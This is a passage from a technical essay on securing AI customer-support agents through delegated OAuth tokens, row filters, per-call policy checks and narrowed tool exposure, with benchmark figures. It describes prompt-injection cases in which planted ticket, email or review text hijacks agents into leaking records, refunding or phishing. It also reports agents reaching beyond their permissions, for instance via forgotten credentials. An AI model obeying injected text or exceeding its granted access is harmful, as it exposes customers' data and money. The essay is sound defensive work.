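Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced, differed even more from the formula. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight and been practically certain of success long before the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the success rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%. In a restricted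 coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, so the same model can be quite safe or quite vulnerable depending on the environment it runs in.

The figure of 0.88 for flagships needs the same caution because it uses the mean for 15 models, and a company normally runs its agent on one or two. The formula gives 0.60 after ten tries for GLM-5.2, which has a rate of 0.087. The sweep gives no rate to use for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no unauthorised attempts.

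So the formula tends to overestimate the effect of repeating a fixed attack. It can also underestimate the danger, because a capable attacker changes the wording, watches the replies and looks for situations where the agent complies, rather than choosing situations at random. Zenity's researchers did something similar with the replica of McKinsey's agent, using its first answers to make their later emails more precise. In the example above, the attacker only needs to find one of the ten vulnerable situations, after which the attack works every time.

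A malicious message that works on one agent may also work on other people's agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can write one email, send it to a thousand inboxes, and compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

Companies have long given human support staff broad access to records along with a written policy on using it, but the same arrangement may be riskier with an agent because a successful trick is easier to repeat. People also fall for tricks, as they did in the thefts of Salesforce data in 2025, but a caller who fools one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or may have heard about the first call. Every conversation with the retailer's agent runs on the same model and instructions, so a wording that gets past them once could keep working until somebody notices.

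## Giving each call the customer's own permissions

The harm a successful attack can do depends on the credential the agent's code attaches to each call. The retailer uses one service account for everything. It could instead set up a separate account for each tool, or have its server obtain short-lived credentials for Ana's session. The table compares these three options, leaving out the email system and assuming every customer has as many records as Ana. A hijacked agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions.

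| Arrangement | Records a hijacked agent can read in Ana's chat | Records that one stolen credential opens | How long a stolen credential works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account | About 2.2 million | About 2.2 million | Until somebody changes it |
| One account per tool | About 2.2 million | 200,000 to 800,000 | Until somebody changes it |
| Session credentials, one per back end | 11 | 1 to 4 | Minutes |

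Separate accounts do little against prompt injection, even though they look like least privilege. The agent still has every tool, so it can read every profile with one account and every invoice with another. Separate accounts help more when a credential leaks, since someone who stole the profile account's credential would get 200,000 profiles but no invoices. The company can also give each account fewer permissions, for instance by making the invoice account read-only.

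Session credentials cut the number of records the hijacked agent could reach to 11, because each back end receives Ana's identity with the request and can refuse access to anything that isn't hers.

### From Ana's login to her invoice

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. The program presents a token, a piece of data that represents its permissions. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another, which can be narrower. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. At the retailer, an exchange could work like this:

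1. Ana signs in to the website, and the login service gives the retailer's server a token that identifies her.
2. She asks about an invoice, and the model chooses the invoice tool.
3. The server's code sends a request to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The request contains Ana's token, a second token identifying the agent, the name of the back end, and the access needed there, called the scope.
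4. The authorization server validates both tokens, checks that this agent may act for Ana, and issues a new token.
5. The code attaches the new token to the call. The invoice system checks it and searches only Ana's invoices.

The new token would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the invoice system does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana's customer number | Returns only this customer's rows |
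| Actor | The support agent | Logs the agent and applies any limits on it |
| Audience | The invoice system | Rejects tokens meant for other systems |
| Scope | Read invoices | Refuses changes and refunds |
| Expiry | One minute from now | Rejects the token after that |

The one-minute lifetime comes from an example in the standard. The server can also request one token for several back ends, but then every scope applies at every back end. If it requested read and refund scopes for the order and invoice systems, it would get four permissions when it might need only two. The server can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each back end.

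Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so the invoice system cannot distinguish the agent from her, whereas a delegation token identifies both. Either would limit the agent to Ana's records, but with delegation the invoice system can also log that the support agent read an invoice on Ana's behalf. It can also give the agent less access than Ana, for example by withholding card details that she can see on the website.

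Adopting the standard does not guarantee delegation, because the agent's token is optional in the request and the authorization server can leave the agent's identity out of the new one. The standard also leaves the wider trust arrangements to each company. If the retailer's authorization server accepted any customer token that the agent's code had made for itself, the code could obtain access to every customer, much as it can with the service account.

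When several agents handle a request, the token can list each of them. The standard requires back ends to ignore all but the latest agent when deciding on access. The list would help an investigator trace a leak like the one in the OMNI-LEAK experiment, but a back end that followed the standard would not use the earlier entries to block one.

### Filtering the rows

The token protects customers only if the invoice system uses the customer number in it to filter the rows of its database. Ana's search for invoice 5001 then matches only an invoice that has that number and belongs to her. If 5001 is Ben's, the search finds nothing. The reply should be the same as for a number that doesn't exist, or an attacker could use the difference to learn which numbers are in use.

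Developers can write the filter into each query or attach it to the database table. A rule on the table is safer because it also covers queries where a developer forgot the filter. However, applications often reuse open database connections, so the code has to set the customer again for every request. Otherwise, a connection still set to Ben's number would return his rows to Ana.

*AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, a blog post by the web development company Pixelworx, describes a small 2026 test of ownership checks. A developer built a fictional shop, gave an agent tools for looking up and cancelling orders, and asked it to do both with a stranger's order. Without an ownership check in the tools, the most advanced of three models refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. With the check, none of the three disclosed anything, and customers could still see their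 own orders.

Pixelworx sells this kind of development work, and the test was small. The absence of leaks is also unsurprising with a working filter. It is more informative that the model was cautious about cancellations but not about lookups. A retailer that tested only harmful-looking actions could wrongly conclude that its agent protected customers' data.

A row filter does not affect the text inside a row. If a clerk pasted Ben's order number into Ana's ticket, the agent could still read the number, though it could no longer open the order. If the clerk pasted Ben's address, the agent could disclose it.

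### Why the server must supply the customer number

The filter works only if the customer number comes from Ana's login. If the model supplies the number, the filter returns the records of whichever customer that number belongs to.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. Traditionally these parts, such as the core of an operating system, behave predictably, and engineers can sometimes prove that they enforce a rule. A language model, however, can give different outputs for the same input. The researchers recommend using reliable information from outside the model to settle its decisions, and Ana's login session provides such information.

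The simplest way to apply this is to remove the customer number from the tool's inputs. The model calls a tool that fetches the latest order, and the server fills in the customer from the session. The model then can't pass Ben's number to the tool, even when following an injected instruction. The model still has to supply some values, such as an invoice number when Ana asks about one of her four invoices, and the row filter ensures that the invoice is hers. The server should also keep tokens out of the model's context, where the agent could leak them.

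### Two agents in Slack

Agents with too much authority also exist outside researchers' replicas. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026, describes a month-long red-team exercise (an attack carried out to find weaknesses) against two agents in everyday use inside Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers.

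The agents acted through service accounts that had too much access, instead of with the permissions of the person asking. Prompt injection also made them reveal part of a service account's credentials. With the full credentials, an attacker could have bypassed the agent and any limits in its software.

Delegated credentials would have fixed the service-account fault, but not necessarily the others. In Slack threads with several participants, an agent mixed up their contexts and leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. An agent could fetch one employee's email with that employee's own token and still show it to everyone in the thread. The software therefore has to keep each person's data in a separate context, or limit a shared thread to data that everyone in it may see. The retailer's chats have only one customer each, but the agent could cause a similar leak if it kept notes from Ben's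 conversation and used them in Ana's.

Access to GitHub, a site where developers store code, continued after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Beede's abstract does not give the cause, but careless use of token exchange could have the same result. Under the standard, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens obtained with it, so an invoice token could still work after Ana logs out. This is a serious problem if the token lasts for months, but not if it expires within a minute.

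The red team also got an agent to post a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read. Limiting the agent to the requester's permissions would have prevented this only if the requester could not post there. The abstract gives no success rates, so the findings show that these faults occur in working agents but not how easily an attacker could exploit them.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

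Criminals can also exploit standing credentials, which work whether or not a customer is present, without attacking a model. Companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to their Salesforce systems, and OAuth tokens gave it continuing access.

Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. The data included support cases and records of accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Support cases are a likely place to find these, since customers sometimes paste them into requests for help.

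The attacker stole data on a large scale. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, but that figure doesn't establish that the attacker took data from all of them. Google's written report gives no total.

The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens' narrow permissions limited the damage. They worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not open the rest of a company's mail.

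Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. They included refresh tokens, which a program stores and uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Shortening the life of access tokens therefore gives little protection if a thief can also take the refresh tokens.

The retailer could avoid storing either kind by obtaining each customer's token from a live login. If 50 customers were chatting when a thief copied all the active tokens, those tokens would open at most 550 records, not 2.2 million. A thief who kept access to the server could collect more as other customers signed in, so the server would still need protection.

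Most tokens of this kind work for anyone who holds them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends narrow tokens that are valid for only one recipient. It also points to DPoP, an OAuth extension that makes a program prove it holds a particular secret key before it can use a token, so a stolen token is useless without the key. In September, NIST and the security agency CISA completed guidance on protecting tokens. It covers how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026).

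### Standards for agents' identities

Token exchange has been available since January 2020, so a retailer that controls its own login service and back ends can use it now. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, also builds on OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes OAuth as the protocol's main way of authorizing agents' access. But using OAuth does not by itself limit a tool to Ana's records, since Drift's tokens were also OAuth tokens. A company still has to decide whose permissions the token represents and make the back end enforce them.

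Booth and colleagues asked for advice on several unsettled questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. Permissions on individual records do not settle the second question because of the mosaic effect.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The paper proposed starting with agents that companies use internally and perhaps covering public-facing ones later, so retailers may wait some time for guidance written for them.

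Sources agree more widely that an agent should have its own identity. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, requires this, and NIST's post recommends it. It is less clear how a token should represent the agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications do this inconsistently and proposes a common format that separates the customer, the agent and the registered software. This is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and the April version expired on 1 November 2026.

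The lack of a common format matters most when a token passes between companies, for example from the retailer's server to a CRM that another firm runs. Permissions can also be too coarse, since a scope such as "read invoices" cannot limit access to one invoice. NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions, and Transaction Tokens, a design meant to narrow permissions as one program passes work to another.

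A company that buys an agent platform also depends on how the platform handles identity. The ServiceNow agents in the BodySnatcher case ran with the permissions of the user they served, while Zenity's replica in Copilot Studio used connections that its builder had set up. A buyer should find out whose permissions each tool uses, since these may differ even between tools on the same agent.

### When there is no customer login to use

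Visitors who have not signed in have no token to exchange. Many of their questions, such as those about opening hours, don't require customer records, so the server can give the agent a guest credential that opens none. If a guest wants to track a parcel, the server can send a code to the email address on the order and then issue a credential for that order alone. A mistake about the guest's identity would then expose one record instead of 11.

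Some agents work when no customer is present, for instance to answer overnight email. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists this among the main use cases for agent authorization and links it to "durable delegated authority". But a durable token for every customer would recreate the risk in the Drift case. The retailer could instead issue a credential when a job starts, limited to the customer whose login created the ticket. For an email from an unverified address, the agent could prepare a general reply and ask the customer to sign in for anything personal.

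A support clerk may be entitled to open all 2.2 million records, so if a staff-facing agent has the clerk's permissions, an attacker who plants text in Ana's ticket can direct it to any of them. The agent's credential should cover only those of Ana's records that the clerk may see, which brings the limit back to 11. Some jobs need many customers' records, such as finding everyone who bought a faulty kettle. The retailer can run those jobs separately, with an agent that does not read customers' messages.

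Old systems that accept only one account need a small program in front of them. The program holds the account's credential, accepts Ana's token, and passes on only her records. If the old system cannot search by customer, the program must discard other people's records before the model receives them. The retailer must also block every route to the old system that bypasses the program. Someone could still steal the program's powerful credential, but its code is fixed, so a developer can inspect the ownership check.

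The retailer should also cut off the agent's access to the old service account. NIST's post warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

Customers may also use agents of their own. If Ana gives her password to an AI assistant that shops for her, the retailer may be unable to tell the assistant from Ana, and its logs would record the assistant's actions as hers. NIST notes that work on giving such agents credentials tied to their users is still at an early stage.

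### Misusing the customer's own access

An agent whose token carries only the customer's own permissions can still harm that customer. Text planted in a ticket could make it send the customer's invoices to a stranger, cancel their orders or change their delivery address. The customer is entitled to do all these things, so a permission check would allow them. A read-only token would stop the agent from cancelling orders or changing addresses, but not from sending out what it had read.

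A limit of 11 records per session also does not limit the total across sessions. Suppose the agent reads product reviews when customers ask for advice, and an attacker hides instructions in a review of a popular kettle. If 500 customers ask about the kettle in a day and the attack works every time, it could expose 5,500 records, even though the agent reads only the current customer's data in each session.

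## Checking each call against rules the model cannot change

A credential for Ana's records only limits whose data the agent can use, but not what it may do with that data. Ana may be entitled to a refund, so the refund tool has to work in her session. If the retailer wants a clerk to approve any refund above $100, it can enforce that rule with ordinary code that checks every call before it runs.

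### Valid arguments and authorized arguments

Capability gating sets in advance which tools are available to an agent, while per-call authorization checks each call, including its argument values, before allowing it to run. If the retailer gives the agent a refund tool and runs whatever call the model writes, it has only capability gating, and the model's output determines which order is refunded and for how much.

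Most tools also have a schema, which describes the form each argument must take. The refund tool's schema might require an eight-digit order number and a numeric amount. It would reject "my latest order" as an order number, but it would accept Ben's order number, which has eight digits. To detect that the order isn't Ana's, the software needs information from outside the call, such as a list of her orders.

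*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. Capability gating covers only the first, which is which tools the agent can see. The other four are whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which argument values the agent may use, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority one agent passes to another.

### What three frameworks check by default

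In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public source code for LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general frameworks for building agents, and the third connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for any code that checks a call's argument values against a policy, and refuses unauthorized ones, before the call takes effect.

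| Framework | Default controls | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Finds the tool by name and usually checks the form of the arguments | Checking the values; adding the optional human approval step |
| LlamaIndex | Confirms that the named tool exists | Checking the values; writing any approval step into the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the permissions of the API key | Checking the amount, customer and other details of each payment |

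All three frameworks had capability gating by default, but none had per-call authorization. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built tools for a simulated shop and supplied a fixed model output that would redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call as written, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

These are weak defaults, not confirmed vulnerabilities in any company's product. The audit did not test live services or cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply further checks. A framework's developers can't know which orders belong to Ana, so they can reasonably leave the rules to the retailer. Running a tool that moves money when nobody has written rules for it is harder to justify. A safer default would refuse such calls until the retailer had attached a policy.

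### Decision and enforcement

Security engineers divide the check between two components. A policy decision point evaluates a proposed call against the company's rules. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system in which it can allow the call, deny it or require a person's approval. A policy enforcement point is the code that intercepts the call, requests a decision and carries out the decision. At the retailer, this code would run after the model has written a tool's arguments and before the server attaches a credential.

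The decision point needs more than the call itself. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists its inputs as the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, any destination such as a web address, and counts of recent calls. Ana's identity, like the customer number, should come from her login session, not from the model.

The company can put the enforcement point inside the agent's software, in a separate program beside it, or in a gateway that serves many agents. Wherever it is, every call has to pass through it, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. If a forgotten script lets the agent contact the billing system directly, the refund limit does not apply to those calls.

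The enforcement point should also deny calls when it can't get a decision. An outage at the decision point would then stop the agent from working, but an attacker couldn't remove the refund limit by causing one.

### ScopeGate's checks, in order

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a small program that makes these decisions without using a language model. It applies the following checks:

1. **Tool:** If the policy doesn't list the tool, ScopeGate denies the call.
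2. **Argument values:** If the policy restricts an argument to certain values, such as approved payout accounts, any other value leads to a denial.
3. **Amount:** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number from zero up to the limit.
4. **Duplicate protection:** Some tools that make changes require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a back end recognise a repeated request. The key must come from trusted software, and ScopeGate denies the call if it is missing.
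5. **Default:** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check that applies. Any error also leads to a denial.

The third check requires a valid amount because an early version tested only whether the amount was above the limit. That version accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special value that does not count as greater than anything. The fourth check confirms only that a key is present, so the back end still has to record which keys it has processed and reject repeats.

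ScopeGate blocked all 48 of a fixed set of bypass attempts, which included altered tool names, wrong data types and unusual amounts. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. None of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. Its other proposals were nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate denied none of ten legitimate cases.

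The tests suggest that the program enforces its rules correctly, but the tests were small, the payments were simulated, and the same person wrote the program and designed the tests. Ten legitimate cases are too few to show that false denials are rare. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate of false denials could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

ScopeGate also doesn't control the text the agent sends to the user, which could include anything a lookup has returned, so the retailer has to check lookups as strictly as refunds.

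### Proposed calls in Ana's session

Suppose the retailer's policy lists an order tool and a refund tool, both of which accept only Ana's four order numbers. Refunds can't exceed $100 and need an idempotency key. The policy doesn't list the export tool that the retailer's analysts use.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Ana's latest order | Allow | The tool and order number are both on the list |
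| Look up Ben's order | Deny | The order number is not one of Ana's |
| Refund $60 on Ana's order, with a key | Allow | The order, amount and key all pass |
| Refund $60 on Ana's order, without a key | Deny | Duplicate protection is missing |
| Refund $250 on Ana's order, with a key | Deny | The amount is above $100 |
| Export all orders | Deny | The policy does not list the tool |

Capability gating alone would have stopped only the export. The other five calls use tools the agent needs, and their order numbers and amounts all have the right form. If the decision point can require approval, the retailer could send the $250 refund to a clerk instead of denying it.

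The retailer's server has to get the four order numbers from the order system, using Ana's login. Mellafe Zuvic requires lists like this to stay fixed throughout a conversation so that an attacker can't add to them. But if Ana places a fifth order during the chat, the agent can't help with it until she starts a new chat. A row filter in the order system avoids this problem because it checks ownership on each call.

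### Rules that depend on earlier calls

ScopeGate would allow two $60 refunds with different keys, even though together they exceed $100. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a commercial system that judges each call separately. The decision point can prevent this only if it has a record of earlier refunds.

Other rules depend on where the information in a call came from. Emailing an invoice may be fine if Ana asked for it, but not if text planted in a ticket prompted it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a policy engine that records messages, tool calls and results as a graph. Each event links to the later events it may have influenced. A rule can then block an outgoing email that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, however many steps separate the email from those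 sources.

This kind of rule addresses a problem that Ana's own permissions can't solve. But a support agent reads untrusted text in nearly every conversation, so applying the rule strictly could block many emails that customers want. The retailer could make an exception for messages to the customer's verified address.

Some policy languages cannot express such rules on their own. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, keeps no record of earlier requests. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), this limits its use for tasks where the order of actions matters.

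### Security and task success in larger tests

Security results need to be read alongside the agent's success at legitimate work, because a program that denied every call would be secure but useless. The table compares tests of three policy systems: NOMOS, which turns a company's written policy into rules; Progent, which writes rules for each task; and an engine from the data company Redpanda.

| System and test | Attacks or failures without it | With it | Tasks completed without it | With it |
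|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, its developers' test | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Progent, outside test on banking tasks | 46.5% | 5.6% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, same banking tasks | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Redpanda's engine | 57.6% | 0.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The task figures for Progent and NOMOS come from runs without an attack. Redpanda's tests used different tasks and counted failures differently, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

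*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the tool name and argument values in each call and denies any call its rules don't allow. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether each change would permit any new calls. The system automatically applies changes that only restrict the agent, but can require approval for the rest. In one test, 6% of changes needed approval.

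The 1.0% figure comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in content agents read during banking, travel and office tasks. This test was demanding because Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When people reviewed the rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

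In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran the outside test of Progent, using a smaller model both as the agent and to draft the rules. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient, so rules based on them couldn't limit payments to the right account. Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS, a competing system, and their test had only 16 user tasks, but it does show that Progent's results depend on the model and the kind of request.

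A more basic limitation in customer service is that Progent assumes the user is honest and attacks come from the content the agent reads. In the retailer's chat, the user may be the attacker. If an attacker asks for Ben's order, rules drafted from that request might permit the lookup. The retailer would need to limit what drafted rules can permit by using Progent's fixed rules, which apply to every task and override the drafted ones.

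MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) also depends on the user being trustworthy. It works out the smallest set of OAuth permissions that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to approve any new ones, and then checks each call against the approved set. This suits someone whose assistant manages their own email, but an attacker in the retailer's chat could approve their own request. In BodySnatcher, the attacker exploited a similar fault by supplying confirmation through the conversation they controlled.

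MiniScope also doesn't distinguish between calls that use the same tool with different arguments. If the agent has permission to read orders, MiniScope doesn't prevent a change from Ana's order number to Ben's. It is therefore closer to capability gating than to ScopeGate, although it checks every call.

MiniScope's evaluation measured excess permissions, delay and the burden on users, but not how often attacks succeeded. Simulated requests took 1–6% longer with MiniScope. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, the models often chose too many. The researchers also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. However, MiniScope decides which permissions are smallest by counting operations, so it could treat one deletion as less access than several harmless lookups. *Incomparable Minima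 in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether there is always a single smallest set of permissions.

### A commercial engine that also filters results

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tests a simplified version of Redpanda's engine on simulated Jira and ServiceNow systems. The engine can deny a call, narrow a search before it reaches the back end, and remove records or fields from the result before the model receives them. Narrowing and removal matter to the retailer because a permitted lookup can still return more data than the agent needs.

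The researchers ran 3,621 trials across several setups, with 71 tasks and four models. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. The comparison agents, which had six written rules for handling data, failed in 57.6% of trials, and adding the engine reduced this to 0.2%. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points.

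The written rules mainly changed what the agents disclosed. Compared with agents without them, exact disclosures in the final answer fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. A second model that reviewed outgoing messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly limited because it could block an answer but couldn't undo a change or remove data the agent had already read.

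The drop in completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% overstates how much the engine disrupted legitimate work. The engine was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the scoring counted all 12 as incomplete. If agents without the engine completed those 12 at the average rate, those tasks would account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points lost. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, which is too few to estimate false denials reliably.

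Much of the protection came from filtering results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on calls and records kept 46.7% of trials free of failures. Also removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, and the full set of controls raised it to 100%. Task completion fell from 75.1% to 66.2% across these three setups.

The engine did not prevent models from working out hidden information. In four trials, an agent reconstructed a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched on a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. To prevent such searches, the retailer's search tool should reject conditions on fields the customer isn't allowed to see.

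The result for APort, another commercial system, is more impressive but less informative. Uchibeke, the company's founder, reports that none of 879 attempts in a public contest got a banking agent to make an unauthorized transfer under a strict policy, while 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive one. But the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and set a transfer limit of $0, so it would have blocked every legitimate transfer too. The contest did not measure task success. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the network trip between the customer's server and APort, so delay is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

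### Who writes the rules

The people responsible for a back end usually know best what an agent should be able to do there. In the design that Millstone and colleagues tested, the data's owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it. At the retailer, the billing team could set the $100 refund limit, and the support team could lower it to $50 for its agent but not raise it to $500.

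Either team's rules could be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the policy matches what its owner intended. If the billing team typed $1,000 instead of $100, the software would enforce the $1,000 limit.

Writing precise rules takes time, so companies may want a model to draft them. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this even before the agent is deployed, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rules meant to stop it. This is a strong argument against drafting rules from a customer's conversation. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that reduces the risk by writing each task's policy before the agent starts work, but in a customer chat the task comes from the customer, who is an outsider.

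The argument is weaker when a model drafts rules from the retailer's own written policy, because outsiders can't edit that policy. The main danger is then ordinary error. Yu and colleagues used a model to convert two customer-service policies into rules, and automatic checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a shop (13%). One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could have started.

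After those checks, the shop's rules reduced policy violations from 30.8% to 6.9% of the calls that changed something. The checks could confirm that a rule could work, but not that it expressed the policy correctly. In a test with a telecom company's policy, which said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, a model wrote a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. The researchers caught this by replaying past conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

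In *AutoCedar* (2026), model-drafted policies matched a reference policy in 66.0% of 200 cases when the model worked alone and in 89.0% when a verifier returned errors for it to correct. Even with the verifier, about one policy in nine differed from the reference. The retailer could reasonably use a model for a first draft, then have the responsible team review it and test it on past conversations and on calls it should deny. The agent should not be able to edit the rules once they are in force.

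### Why each back end should check for itself

A central decision point may lack facts that only the back end has. If Ana paid $40 for an order, a $60 refund is under the $100 limit but is still wrong. The billing system can compare the request with what she paid and what it has already refunded. It can do this in the same operation that issues the refund, so two simultaneous requests can't refund the same money twice.

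*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates the danger of leaving these checks to the agent. In the paper's fictional travel company, the booking server required a payment reference but never checked that the payment existed, because its designers assumed the agent had done so. Anyone who misled the agent about the payment could get a free flight. Amit, who works for the security company Akamai, recommends that the booking server look up the reference in the payment records itself, which would work however the attacker had misled the agent.

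A central check also depends on the back end to carry out its decision. In the test of Redpanda's engine, a bug in the simulated back end affected 116 trials and made the search too broad in 65 of them. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the overall result, but a similar fault at the retailer could turn a search limited to Ana into a search of every customer.

The retailer doesn't need to copy every rule into every system. Checks on record ownership, prices and refund balances belong in the back ends, where they also protect the website, the staff software and any agent the retailer adds later. Rules specific to the support agent, such as its lower refund limit, can stay at the central decision point.

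## Limiting which tools are available and how they can be combined

Rules for individual calls have to cover everything the model might propose. The retailer can make that easier by giving the agent fewer and narrower tools.

### Replacing a general query tool

A general query tool accepts a record type and search conditions, and returns whole records. The retailer's agent could use one to answer Ana's question about her latest order, but it could also run any other search the back ends allow. A narrow replacement would take no input from the model. Its code would get Ana's customer number from her login, find her newest order, and return only the status and delivery date.

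In the graph of records, the narrow tool removes the edges out of Ana's order because the tool's result contains no invoice number, address or ticket number. It also removes the edges into Ben's orders because the model has nowhere to enter Ben's number.

| The only tool in Ana's chat | Records in reach with the service account | Records in reach with Ana's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| General query | About 2.2 million | 11 |
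| Status of any of this customer's orders | 4 | 4 |
| Status of this customer's latest order | 1 | 1 |

The narrow tools have the same figures in both columns because their own code restricts them to Ana. This restriction is useful when an old back end accepts only a service account, but a bug in the tool could then expose every order.

A tool that returns only a status, drawn from a short list of fixed values, reduces the number of records exposed and also keeps instructions hidden in a delivery note from reaching the model. Narrow tools also limit what an agent can change. A tool that couldn't write to the price field would have prevented the price cut in Tenable's test.

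But ten narrow tools could together return all of Ana's records, so it also matters which ones the agent has at any moment.

### Exposing a tool only when the task needs it

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called risk-aware causal gating, which recalculates the list of available tools at every step:

1. Developers describe each tool in advance. They list the information it needs, the information it produces and its level of risk. For riskier tools, they also list facts that a trusted source must establish first, such as a confirmed recipient.
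2. The software searches for the best route from what the agent already has to the user's goal, and selects the next tools on that route.
3. It withholds any risky tool whose required facts are missing.
4. If no tools remain, it offers the lowest-risk one that can establish a missing fact. If no trusted tool can do so, the agent stops and requests help from a person.

The method chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool adds 4. A single high-risk step therefore scores 1 + 4λ, while three low-risk steps score 3, so the method chooses the three-step route if λ is above 0.5.

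The researchers tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorization to use it. The researchers attacked each of these tasks with three differently worded injections. For the agent, they used the worst case, a simple script that obeyed every injection if the required tool was available.

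| Tools available to the agent | Risky tools available per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Only the next tools on the route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with risk gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with risk gating (λ = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

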